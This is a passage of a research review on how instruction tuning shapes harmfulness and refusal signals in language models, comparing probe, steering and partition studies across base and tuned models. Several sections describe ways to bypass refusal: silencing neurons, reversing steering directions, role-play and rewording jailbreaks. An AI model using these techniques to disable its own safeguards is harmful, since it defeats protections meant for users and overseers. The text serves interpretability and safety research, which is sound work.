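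In the tuned models, weakening the neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of the eight cases, and the replies remained fluent. In the base models, the same procedure mostly changed the topic of the text. When asked how to pick a lock, the small Llama base model repeated the question. It described lock picking as a learnable skill when its neurons were silenced, and began to discuss padlocks when they were amplified. The tuned version refused, complied when its neurons were silenced, and refused more strongly when they were amplified.

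Herring and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how the model uses an existing distinction. The neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts help determine the subject and wording of a base model's continuation, but after tuning they help determine whether the model answers at all. This explains how harmfulness could be readable at the last token of a base model that seldom refuses, and why so little tuning can change behaviour so much.

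The evidence that the structure exists before tuning is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In Llama-3.2-1B, 82% of the 200 most discriminating neurons were in the last three layers before tuning, and 87% after it. But the pattern was much the same when Herring and colleagues looked for neurons involved in naming capital cities or making verbs agree with their subjects. A model selects its next word in its late layers, so neurons that distinguish almost any two sets of prompts may be concentrated there. The similarity between base and tuned models is therefore weak evidence about how they represent harm.

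Of the 200 neurons selected in the tuned Llama model, only 17 were also among the 200 selected in the base model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the overlap was 28. Random selection from the same layers would produce an overlap of only about one, but the interventions on the base and tuned models still acted on largely different neurons. Some of this difference could be noise, because the selection used only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. Showing that tuning gave old neurons a new function would require intervening on the same neurons in both models.

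Six of the eight base models also refused only 2% to 14% of harmful requests to begin with, so the effect of weakening a refusal mechanism would have been hard to detect. But in the largest Qwen base model, refusals fell from 35% to 21%. That looks like a change in behaviour and suggests that the larger base models may already have something like a weak gate.

### How a defender of Rumbelow's account can reply

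A defender of Rumbelow's account can point out that web text now includes chatbot conversations. A base model that continues a transcript with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" may be imitating an assistant, without any tendency of its own to avoid harm. Several commenters on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* raised this possibility, and one said that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous behavior from a henchman than from an assistant.

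The prompts seem to affect refusals in the way this explanation predicts. In a test reported in the same discussion, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had plain labels for the user and the assistant. When the tester added an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were of the incompetent kind. Refusal rates also vary a good deal between experiments. The Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests for Du and colleagues but 4% for Herring and colleagues, who used a different set of requests.

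Chatbot transcripts can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 1 refused without having seen many. But admissions of ignorance are common on the web and could account for its incompetent refusals. More importantly, to imitate an assistant that declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, a model still needs information about which kind of request it has received. The appeal to imitation succeeds against the claim that base models are disposed to avoid harm, but it doesn't show that this information is missing where the reply begins.

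If base models refuse by imitating assistants, information about harmfulness may reach the start of the reply only when the model treats that point as the start of an assistant's turn. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, the Gemma 2 9B base model refused harmful requests in an altered chat format, whereas Rumbelow used the real Gemma template. A base model's attention could carry the information there in one format but not the other. Both papers' findings would then be correct for the prompts they used, and the third version of Rumbelow's paper reports partial separation at the final token in some base models.

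The other reply is that a model may not use a difference that a probe can read. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example among tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions further trained on harmless data. The further training weakened refusal in 84 of these versions, and one complied with 92% of harmful requests. Yet at the last template token the original probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981 in every version. The gap between the two groups shrank where refusal weakened, but the ranking barely reflected the change in behaviour.

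Cao and colleagues' probes also did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, so part of the near-perfect score reflects where the prompts came from. Both points apply more strongly to base models, where the link to refusal is weaker. If a probe scores 0.93 at the end of a base model's prompt, the model might use harmfulness there, use it only to choose a topic, or just carry an unused trace of the prompt's vocabulary.

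This reply also creates a problem for Rumbelow's account. If tuning makes the model use a weak trace that was already at the final token, it may amplify that trace in place without bringing anything forward from earlier positions. The view that tuning brings the distinction forward needs evidence that activity moves between tokens. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence from Qwen3 models. Before tuning, a neuron in these models responds to harmful words inside the prompt, and after tuning it responds strongly at the start of the assistant's turn.

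## The view that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals at separate tokens

According to Zhao and colleagues, tuned models generally represent harmfulness at the instruction-end token, while the final token mostly carries the decision to refuse. The new distinction that Rumbelow found at the final token might then not be harmfulness at all. A neuron that responds to harmful words before tuning and to the start of the assistant's turn afterwards may have changed its function as well as the position where it responds. In the tuned model, its activity could reflect the coming refusal more than the harm in the request.

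### Requests that models get wrong

Zhao and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They had noticed these models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the request. Since a model has already processed the whole request by the instruction-end token, they wanted to know what changes between that token and the final one.

They sorted requests without jailbreak tricks into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Only the models' mistakes can separate harmfulness from refusal, because otherwise the models refuse exactly the harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, a harmless question about computers, but agrees to write a fake medical study. If the activations at some token reflect harmfulness, the Python question should resemble the cake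 request there, and the fake study should resemble the bomb request. If they reflect refusal, the matches should be reversed.

For each layer and token, Zhao and colleagues found the centre of the refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$, and of the accepted harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{AH}}$. They then checked which centre the activation $h$ of each mistaken case was closer to. In one version of the comparison, the score is

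$$s(h) = \cos(h,\mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h,\mu_{\text{AH}})$$

which is positive if the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the instruction-end token, harmful requests that the model had answered tended to be closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused tended to be closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the final token the pattern reversed, so requests grouped by what the model did with them. Zhao and colleagues also tried the other template tokens after the request and the three tokens before them. Only at the instruction-end token did both kinds of mistake fall on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models.

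They point out a weakness in the result for the final token. A model might answer a harmful request because it misjudged the request as harmless. The request's activation at the final token would then resemble those of harmless requests, even if that token encoded only harmfulness. But the same requests grouped with other harmful requests at the instruction-end token, so the misjudgement would have to arise between the two tokens.

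### Asking whether a request could cause harm

To get stronger evidence, Zhao and colleagues changed the models' activations. They took the harmfulness direction from the instruction-end token and the refusal direction from the final token. In Llama 2, these directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests, so these refusals aren't evidence that the directions do different things.

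The reply inversion task is designed to separate them. The prompt describes what a user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm now has to answer with a word of agreement, while a push towards refusal words favours "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with the cake and bomb requests:

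| Request | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The bomb request tests the refusal direction better than the cake request, where the answer was already "No" before the direction was added. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have left the answer to the bomb request at "Certainly". But the model switched to "No", which denies the harm. The direction's main effect is therefore to promote refusal words, even where they give the wrong answer.

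This is good evidence about one direction at the final token, but activations have thousands of dimensions, so another direction there could still represent harmfulness. The effect of the harmfulness direction has also been hard to reproduce in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered with a harmfulness direction and flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a second test on Llama, with vectors of equal size and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped no judgements and pushed the replies towards "safe".

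The low similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence for separate signals than it appears, because researchers often compute both directions from the same prompts and change only the token at which they take the activations. A low cosine could then mean that the final token carries refusal, but it could also mean that the model represents harmfulness along a different direction there. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness and the later refusal signal. When both directions were taken from the instruction-end token, the cosine was 0.977, which is unsurprising because they came from overlapping sets of prompts. Researchers therefore need behavioural tests, such as reply inversion, to justify the names "harmfulness" and "refusal".

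### How far the separation holds in other models

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in tuned models from five families: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Phi-3-14B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The directions were most clearly separated in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. They chose the layer for each model partly because the directions were far apart there, so the entanglement in Mistral and Qwen is stronger evidence than the separation in the other models.

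It is hard to see why Qwen counts as one of the more entangled models. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the cosine between Qwen's two directions is 0.05 to 0.17 across most layers, about as low as Zhao and colleagues found for Llama 2.

In Llama the separation also depends on the layer. The two directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in layers 20 to 28, so someone who looked only at layer 12 might conclude that harmfulness and refusal are much the same. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar division by depth in a multilingual model, where harm becomes readable in the middle layers, around layer 11. The change that accompanies refusal is about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11, and it is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. Harmfulness and refusal may therefore be separated by layer as much as by token.

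Chua and colleagues also studied successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In Llama, prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues had reported the same pattern for some of their jailbreaks, as their view predicts. But with another attack, which rewords the request until the model complies, the harmfulness signal became negative and the refusal signal was active, yet the model answered. This is further evidence that one signal can be active without the other, but it also means that activity along the refusal direction isn't the same as a decision to refuse.

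### Answered requests that still look harmful

The September 2026 version of Rumbelow's paper contains a similar test of mistakes with a different result. Rumbelow built partitions from the final tokens of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless requests and called a region wholly harmful if all its members came from harmful requests. After tuning, nearly all harmful requests fell in wholly harmful regions at the best layers, including nearly all of those that the models answered.

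| | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Gemma-2-2B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 78 | 34 |
| Of these, in wholly harmful regions | 75 | 32 |
| Wholly harmful regions | 91 | 37 |
| Of these, regions where the model refused every request | 52 | 23 |

The final token appears to carry information about harmfulness in addition to any signal about refusal. If it carried only the decision to refuse, harmful requests that the model answered should share regions with harmless requests, which the model also answers. Only three did in Llama and two in Gemma. Each region should also contain only refused requests or only answered ones, but 39 of Llama's harmful regions and 14 of Gemma's contained at least one request that the model answered.

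Gemma refused 68 of the 78 requests that Llama answered, which suggests that most of them really were harmful. All 68 were in wholly harmful Llama regions, so the three answered requests outside those regions must be among the ten that both models answered. Those ten may have been the mildest.

Rumbelow considers these results consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, and both agree that a model can represent harm without refusing. But their findings differ at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that answered harmful requests resemble answered harmless ones, while Rumbelow found that the two kinds of request are almost always in different regions.

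Some of this disagreement could come from different measures of resemblance. Suppose that at the final token one axis represents refusal and another harmfulness, with accepted harmless requests at (0, 0), refused harmful ones at (10, 4) and answered harmful ones at (2, 4). The answered harmful requests are about 4.5 units from the harmless ones and 8 from the refused ones, so comparing distances to the two centres would group them with the harmless requests. A partition with a radius of 4 units would still separate them from the harmless requests. Both findings would be correct, but the final token would carry harmfulness as well as refusal, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' account.

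The number of harmful regions also fits this interpretation. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more uniform. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the OLMo models, likewise reports that the directions for different kinds of harm are related but never merge into one. If the final token carried only a uniform refusal signal, clustering would be unlikely to divide harmful requests into 91 regions. However, information about the topic could produce that division even if the model did not use it to judge harm.

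Rumbelow's interventions also suggest that the regions reflect more than refusal. In layer 14, replacing the part of each activation that lies along the harmful regions' means with its harmless counterpart made Gemma comply with 88% of harmful requests and Llama with 91%. At the layers where harmful and harmless requests were most clearly separated, the same replacement made them comply with only 22% and 16%. If the separation were mainly the refusal decision, the intervention should work best where the separation is clearest. This isn't conclusive, because the model may already have passed the information on by those later layers.

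The counts also warrant some caution. A region that contains only one request is wholly harmful if that request is harmful. Llama's regions average 13 requests and Gemma's 32, but the harmful requests that the models answered might be in unusually small ones. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the regions may partly reflect style. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because clustering the requests by their words put only 27% of harmful ones in wholly harmful clusters. The result covers only half of Zhao and colleagues' test, the harmful requests that models answered. Harmless requests that models refused would be at least as useful, because finding them in harmless regions would be strong evidence that the regions follow harmfulness.

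The more serious problem is deciding what counts as an answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports an audit of 135 harmful requests whose replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in unusual words. If many of Rumbelow's 107 answered requests in harmful regions received replies like these, a refusal signal could have put those requests there. Repeating the count with only the requests that received harmful help would settle this.

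### Testing both tokens across fifteen models

Mishra and colleagues also provide the best independent test of Zhao and colleagues' view. They studied 15 tuned models and compared cases in which two models disagreed. For models A and B, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered. They then calculated $\pi_{AB}$, the probability that a harm score based on A's activations ranks a request A refused above one A answered, and $\pi_{BA}$, the same probability for B's score and B's refusals. Their statistic is

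$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose both scores reflect only the text of the request and are therefore identical. B answered every request that A refused, so if $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.7, $\pi_{BA}$ must be 0.3 and the statistic is 0. If each score instead follows its own model's behaviour and both probabilities are 0.7, the statistic is 0.4.

Mishra and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' scoring method to 1,048 requests and found a median score of 0.04 at the instruction-end token and 0.23 at the final token. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal word scored 0.45. Activations at the instruction-end token are thus nearly independent of whether a particular model will refuse, while those at the final token track its decision to a considerable extent. This strongly supports Zhao and colleagues' view, because the result holds across many more models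 and doesn't depend on comparing directions.

However, a probe trained to detect harm can find a signal at the final token that depends much less on refusal. Mishra and colleagues also trained probes at this token, using 500 or 2,000 examples each of harmful and harmless requests. The probes separated familiar kinds of requests almost perfectly, and on reworded requests they were about as independent of the models' refusals as readings from the instruction-end token. The probes' statistic was 0.12 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 for Zhao and colleagues' method at the same token. That method compares group averages, so it mostly picks up refusal at the final token, where refusal is the largest difference.

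In the first 40% of layers of Mishra and colleagues' models, the final token was as independent of refusal as the instruction-end token. Its connection to refusal appeared about halfway through the model and was strongest in the last layers. This could help explain Rumbelow's result for Llama, whose clearest separation is in layer 17 of 32, near the point where refusal begins to dominate. It is less helpful for Gemma, whose clearest separation is in layer 18 of 26, because by that depth the final token in Mishra and colleagues' models already tracked refusal closely. Their models didn't include the two that Rumbelow studied, so the depths may not carry over exactly.

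The same paper gives reason to doubt how accurately harmfulness can be read from the instruction-end token. Zhao and colleagues had used the signal there to build Latent Guard, a detector of harmful requests. On requests with persuasive framing, they reported that it was 75% accurate with Qwen 2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. But on the reworded requests that Mishra and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in all 15 models, including on persuasive requests. Even a simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against a median of 0.62 for Latent Guard.

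The signal at the instruction-end token is largely independent of refusal, but it may reflect alarming wording more than a concept of harm. A probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind handled persuasive framing much better than Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, so the token holds more information than Latent Guard extracts. But overall, the probe was only about as good as a classifier that didn't use the model's activations.

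### Three meanings of "move"

Rumbelow's proposal that tuning moves the harmfulness distinction to the final token could mean that tuning relocates the distinction, copies it or converts it into something else. We would expect to see different results in a tuned model in each case.

| What tuning does | Harmfulness at earlier tokens | A harmful request that the model answers, at the final token |
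|---|---|---|
| Relocates harmfulness | Weaker than before tuning, or absent | Resembles other harmful requests |
| Copies harmfulness | Still present | Resembles other harmful requests |
| Converts harmfulness into refusal | Still present | Resembles requests that the model answers |

Instruction tuning is unlikely to literally move the harmfulness distinction from earlier tokens to the final one. Attention doesn't delete anything from earlier tokens, so tuning would also have to weaken the original representation. Zhao and colleagues found that tuned models still represent harmfulness at the instruction-end token, which rules out a complete move. Their study included no base models, so it can't rule out that tuning weakened the representation there and moved the distinction partially.

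For the same reason, the study can't show that tuning produced the division between harmfulness and refusal. Its closest equivalent to a before-and-after comparison is an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues further trained instruction-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models' behaviour changed, but their internal representation of harmfulness hardly did. However, these models were already instruction-tuned when the experiment began, and the extra training was meant to undo the effect of that tuning on refusals.

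Rumbelow's count of answered requests supports copying, because those requests still look harmful at the final token. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of mistakes supports conversion. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that both happen, perhaps at different depths. A tuned model could copy harmfulness to the final token in its earlier layers, then use it there to produce a refusal signal in later ones. "Move" would then describe the first step fairly but would be misleading for the second, because a different signal finally determines the reply.

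Conversion requires the refusal decision to depend on harmfulness, and Reblitz-Richardson has some causal evidence that it does, from swapping activations between matched requests in the tuned OLMo-3-7B. Swapping only the component along a single harm direction had about a third of the effect on refusal that a full swap had. Harmfulness is therefore one input to the decision, but most of the effect came from something else.

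Reblitz-Richardson also used OLMo's checkpoints to compare a tuned model with its base model, a comparison that Zhao and colleagues lack. The direction in the base model was computed from the same contrast between requests as the tuned model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance, and it barely changed over the last part of pretraining. For moral content, the base and tuned models' directions had a similarity of about 0.76. This suggests that tuning created most of the refusal signal, as conversion implies, but left much of the model's existing moral representation in place.

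## Does the base model's final token lack the distinction, or does the method miss it?

Rumbelow's account holds only if the base model's final token lacks something that the tuned model's final token has. In the May experiment, the base model's final token seemed to lack the distinction entirely. The base Gemma-2-2B put 569 of 600 prompts in one final-token region, and 52% of those were harmful, about the same share as in the whole set. The third version of the paper, dated September 2026, replaces that experiment with a larger one in which base models separate some harmful prompts from harmless ones. The dispute is now about this partial separation, and it is far from clear that harmfulness produces it.

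### The September experiment

For the third version, Rumbelow ran the same 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts, all in chat format, through the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rumbelow partitioned the final-token activations with the threshold at the 12th percentile, then measured harmful coverage, the share of harmful prompts that fall in regions containing only harmful prompts.

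| Model | Harmful coverage before tuning | Harmful coverage after tuning, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% to 23%, depending on the layer | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% to 53% in layers 10 to 14, 18% in the last layer | 100% (rounded) |

Very small regions could inflate these scores, but coverage fell to almost nothing when Rumbelow shuffled the labels, as one would expect if the regions were reasonably large. If half the prompts are labeled harmful at random, a prompt with that label in a region of two has a 50% chance of matching the other prompt. In a region of 13, the average size of the tuned Llama's wholly harmful regions, the chance that the other 12 are all labeled harmful is 1 in 4,096.

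The base models' scores therefore reflect more than luck, and "partial separation, by topic" describes them better than "no separation". Suppose 40 of the harmful prompts ask how to break into email accounts and none of the harmless prompts mentions email. A model that sorts prompts by subject will put those 40 in a region of their own, which counts as wholly harmful even if the model represents nothing about harm. Requests for poisons might end up among harmless chemistry questions and add nothing to the score. A base model that sorts by subject will therefore get an intermediate score, which depends on which subjects the harmless prompts cover.

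Tuning still makes a large difference: with the same prompts, and so the same overlap in subjects, coverage rose from at most 23% to 99% in Gemma and from at most about half to nearly all in Llama. Something that distinguishes the two sets of prompts becomes much more prominent at the final token after tuning. But the base Llama's scores suggest that it is already present before tuning. At the best middle layer, about half the harmful prompts are in regions of their own, compared with 18% at the last layer. The late layers of a base model prepare a prediction of the next word, and a difference that doesn't help with that prediction may well shrink there. On this reading, the base model carries the information to the final token but makes little use of it.

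### Why the May result looked like an absence

The two experiments differ in their prompts, layers and scoring, and in which tokens were used to build the partition. The choice of tokens, together with the coarser threshold that came with it, probably caused the change in results, though this is an inference from how the method works and not a result in either version of the paper. In May, Rumbelow pooled the activations from all token positions, which can leave the threshold too wide to divide the final tokens. The region counts are consistent with this explanation, since the 600 final tokens occupied only four of the base model's 77 regions and five of the tuned model's 207, and nearly all the other regions covered only other tokens. Rebuilding the May partitions from the final tokens of the same 600 prompts would show how much of the original result came from pooling.

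The choice of score matters nearly as much. By the third version's standard, the May experiment found no advantage for the tuned model. The tuned model's main final-token region held all 300 harmful prompts in the experiment and 105 harmless ones, making it 74.1% harmful. Because the region wasn't wholly harmful, the tuned model's harmful coverage would have been zero. The base model's main region held 298 of the 300 harmful prompts, so its coverage could have been at most 0.7%.

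A more forgiving score reproduces the original result. It is based on guessing each prompt's label from its region alone, always choosing the more common label in that region.

| May partition, layer 20 | Harmful coverage | Prompts labelled correctly from their region |
|---|---|---|
| Base Gemma-2-2B | at most 0.7% | about 55% |
| Tuned Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 82.5% |

Coverage is also fragile, because a single harmless prompt can disqualify a region of any size. When Rumbelow processed the May activations in a different order, the tuned model's refusal region shrank to 279 prompts, and the model refused at least 98% of them. Coverage would be at least 93% if all 279 were harmful, but the region would add nothing to coverage if even one was harmless.

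The same tuned Gemma has zero coverage under one procedure and 99% under the other. The tuned model's behaviour proves that the distinction exists there, so the procedure that gave zero missed it completely. That procedure therefore can't establish that the base model lacks the distinction. The September figures are a better guide because the partition contains only final tokens, but they still cover only one percentile and use a strict score.

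### Equal percentiles and equal numbers of regions

A partition with more regions will usually have more pure ones, even if what the model represents hasn't changed. Shuffling the labels shows that purity doesn't arise by chance, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because finer regions also follow subjects more closely. If a region for computer questions splits into password theft, spreadsheets and printers, the password theft region becomes wholly harmful. Using the 12th percentile for both models doesn't guarantee partitions of the same size, so an appendix to the third version compares the models at matched partition sizes, which is the right control for this objection.

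Even then, the two models' regions may divide prompts by different properties. Suppose both models have 40 regions, and the base model's final-token activations differ mostly with the prompt's length and style, perhaps because it has hardly seen the chat template before. Its regions will then divide prompts by length and style, while the tuned model's will divide them by whatever differences are largest after tuning. Low coverage in the base model would then mean only that harmfulness isn't among its largest differences at that position.

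### What else separates the two sets of prompts

As in most of these experiments, the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, which differ in vocabulary, length, phrasing and punctuation. Cao and colleagues list this as one limitation of their work, since a probe may respond to length or style rather than harmfulness.

Rumbelow got 27% coverage by clustering the September prompts by word frequency alone. The tuned models score far higher, but base Gemma never exceeds 23% at any layer, so its separation could come entirely from which words the prompts contained. Base Llama does better than word frequency in at least some of its middle layers, reaching up to 53%, but worse in its last. The comparison is rough because the word-based score would change with the number of clusters. Still, it gives no clear evidence that base Gemma represents harmfulness at the final token,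 and some evidence that base Llama does.

#### The last word of the request

Punctuation is a serious problem for measuring harmfulness at the end of an instruction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 small models from separate pretraining runs. As a control, they computed a harm direction for each model at the instruction-end token, where Zhao and colleagues had located harmfulness. Differences in which token ended the instruction accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation along that direction in 71 of the 75 runs, and for 3% to 5% in the other four.

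A difference in the prompts probably explains this. Of the harmful instructions that Chang and colleagues used to compute the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The rule "harmful if it ends in a word" would label 84% of the harmful instructions and 81% of the harmless ones correctly. Such a rule is very easy to find at the instruction-end token, because the activation there starts as that token's embedding, and the embedding of "bomb" differs from that of a full stop in many ways unrelated to harm. Chang and colleagues decided they could not use the direction as a comparison for refusal.

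Their models had all received safety training, so the result isn't a measurement of base models, but the flaw is in the prompts and would affect a base model too. It could also distort both sides of Rumbelow's comparison. Although the final token is the same line break in every prompt, attention can carry forward to it the fact that the request ended without a full stop, just as it can carry forward a mention of a bomb. Chang and colleagues also subtracted the average for each ending token and found that the remaining projections still agreed fairly well between pretraining runs of the same data, with a correlation of 0.74 in the 21 datasets where every run had the problem. So the direction contains something else about the prompt that different runs learn in common, though it's still unclear whether that is harm.

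#### Harm directions in a model that has learned nothing

An untrained network is the most informative control. Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions across 39 checkpoints of the OLMo 3 7B model, from random initial weights to the finished chat model. For each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violation and financial crime, they computed a difference in means from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, then tested how well the resulting direction ranked new prompts.

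With test prompts from the same sources as the training prompts, the ranking was already very good at or near initialisation. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so the test must have been measuring something else. Maruyama and Pace suspect it was picking up individual words, which is plausible. Each word in an untrained network has its own random vector, and attention with random weights mixes in the earlier tokens roughly evenly. An activation late in the prompt therefore holds a scrambled but usable record of the prompt's words. A direction computed from a thousand examples of each kind can pick out the words common in one set and rare in the other.

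To test this, the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts. For some kinds of harm, the scores at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. For violence and privacy, the scores stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the rewording had left some clue in place.

The scores became believable only with closely matched prompts, which Maruyama and Pace borrowed from *False Sense of Security*, a study of harm probes. These prompts replace harmful content with harmless content but keep the sentence structure, much as "cake" replaces "bomb" in the example from the first section. On these prompts, the untrained network scored close to chance, and the scores rose more or less steadily during training. When the harmless versions also had new phrasing and sentence structure, high scores reappeared early in training, because sentence form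 alone was enough to tell the two sets apart.

The steady rise on matched prompts is good evidence that pretraining teaches a model something about dangerous content beyond a list of words. It also means that a probe's score on a base model isn't very informative until you subtract the same probe's score on an untrained copy.

#### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A model might learn that bombs, poisons and killing belong together without distinguishing dangerous requests from innocent ones that mention them. Harmless requests such as "How to kill a Python process" test for this. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of such requests as harmful. Probes on the first layer, just after the embedding, did about as well on familiar prompts as probes on the middle and last layers, and all of them did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The model has done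 almost no processing by the first layer, so the deeper probes probably relied on equally simple clues.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is more directly relevant, because its probes were trained on base models, in four model families. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a classifier that saw only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that such probes "only partly" detect anything beyond the words. That seems right, since a classifier that reacted only to alarming words should flag nearly all of these harmless prompts, while one that detected what was being requested should flag very few.

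The probe results that favour the rival view come from Lee and colleagues, whose scores above 0.9 on base models show that the two sets of prompts are easy to tell apart there. It is unknown how much of those scores would remain after matching the prompts and accounting for an untrained baseline, and the OLMo results suggest that the drop could be large.

In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) matched 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts by token count, which removes length as a confound. They compared activations at three places in five tuned models, measuring separation as the distance between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups.

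| Where the activations come from | Separation between harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Average over all tokens | 1.98 to 4.63 |
| Final token | 2.78 to 7.35 |

The weak result at the first token is expected, because a model can't use words that come later. The separation at the end of a tuned model's prompt is large and doesn't depend on length. But the prompts still come from different sources, which is worrying because one of the eight chat-formatted models in the same paper had its strongest separation in the first of its 32 layers, and the researchers warn that an early peak can reflect the format of the input.

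The paper does not separately measure how well base models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Its method searches for directions along which final-token activations vary a lot in the tuned model but little in the base model. In four tuned models, including Gemma-2-9B, harmful and harmless prompts were about three standard deviations apart along such directions, even on prompts not used to choose them. Tuning evidently creates separation at the final token along directions where the base model's activations vary little. This supports the part of Rumbelow's claim that concerns the tuned model, but the base model may still distinguish the same prompts along other directions, which the search is designed to exclude.

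### When probes and partitions disagree

A base model can have both a probe score above 0.9 and a harmful coverage of 20% at the same position. This is possible because a probe can use a weak direction that a partition misses, since the partition sorts by the largest differences.

A small experiment in the third version of Rumbelow's paper shows this happening in the base Gemma-2-2B. The prompts were strings such as "40 (blue) red", with a number, one colour in brackets and a different colour at the end. Rumbelow partitioned the last token's activations in layer 12. A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour, regardless of the colour in brackets. A finer threshold gave seven regions, which matched the six possible pairs of colours almost perfectly. An even finer one gave 29, which again matched the pairs poorly.

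The colour in brackets comes before the last token, so attention must have carried it there. The base model's last token held that information, but the coarse partition didn't show it. The information was still in the distances to the three regions, with the nearest corresponding to the final colour, the second nearest to the bracketed colour and the third to the missing colour. Harmfulness in a base model could similarly be present at the final token but outweighed by something else. Rumbelow notes that a factor that is always in the background may need a partition so fine that it becomes hard to interpret.

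Partitions don't always lose this much. In the earlier version of the paper, Rumbelow replaced each activation from the same layer with only its nearest region, out of 203, and its closeness to that region. Probes trained on this description were 93.0% accurate on a standard set of classification tasks, compared with 95.9% for probes trained on the full activations. The partition loses little information about labels that follow the large differences in a text. So if a distinction vanishes in a partition, it is probably small at that position, provided that the threshold suits the tokens.

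A partition can also succeed where a linear probe fails. Suppose activations point in one of four directions on a circle, with weapons requests at 0 degrees, cookery questions at 90, fraud requests at 180 and gardening questions at 270. With a threshold of 30 degrees, the partition has four pure regions and harmful coverage is 100%. But no single direction for the probe has both harmful subjects at one end and both harmless ones at the other. Along any direction, a harmful request ranks above a harmless one only half the time, which is chance.

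This is unlikely to be a common problem in practice, because activations have thousands of dimensions and some direction nearly always works. But so many dimensions also make overfitting easy. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the September experiment used 2,352 prompts. With nearly as many dimensions as prompts, a linear rule can almost certainly fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. A probe's score on its training prompts is therefore meaningless, and its score on new prompts from the same collections doesn't mean very much. A partition can't overfit the labels this way, because it is made without them.

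### An experiment that could decide the matter

Rumbelow's claim and its rivals make different predictions about how much more a base model's final token reveals about harmfulness than the words of the prompt do. Measuring this properly requires better prompts than any of these experiments used to test a base model's final token.

The prompts should come in pairs that share their structure, length and ending but differ in whether they ask for something harmful, such as "Make a cake" and "Make a bomb". Some pairs should have alarming words in both prompts, such as "How do I poison a dog?" and "How do I treat a poisoned dog?" Across the whole set, a classifier that uses only the words should do little better than chance. An untrained copy of the model should do no better, and if it does, the prompts still contain a clue to which ones are harmful.

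Each prompt should then go through the base and tuned models in two formats. The first is the official chat template. The second should be a format common in the base model's training data, such as a plain page of questions and answers that ends with "Answer:", because the base model may not have learned that an answer begins where the template ends.

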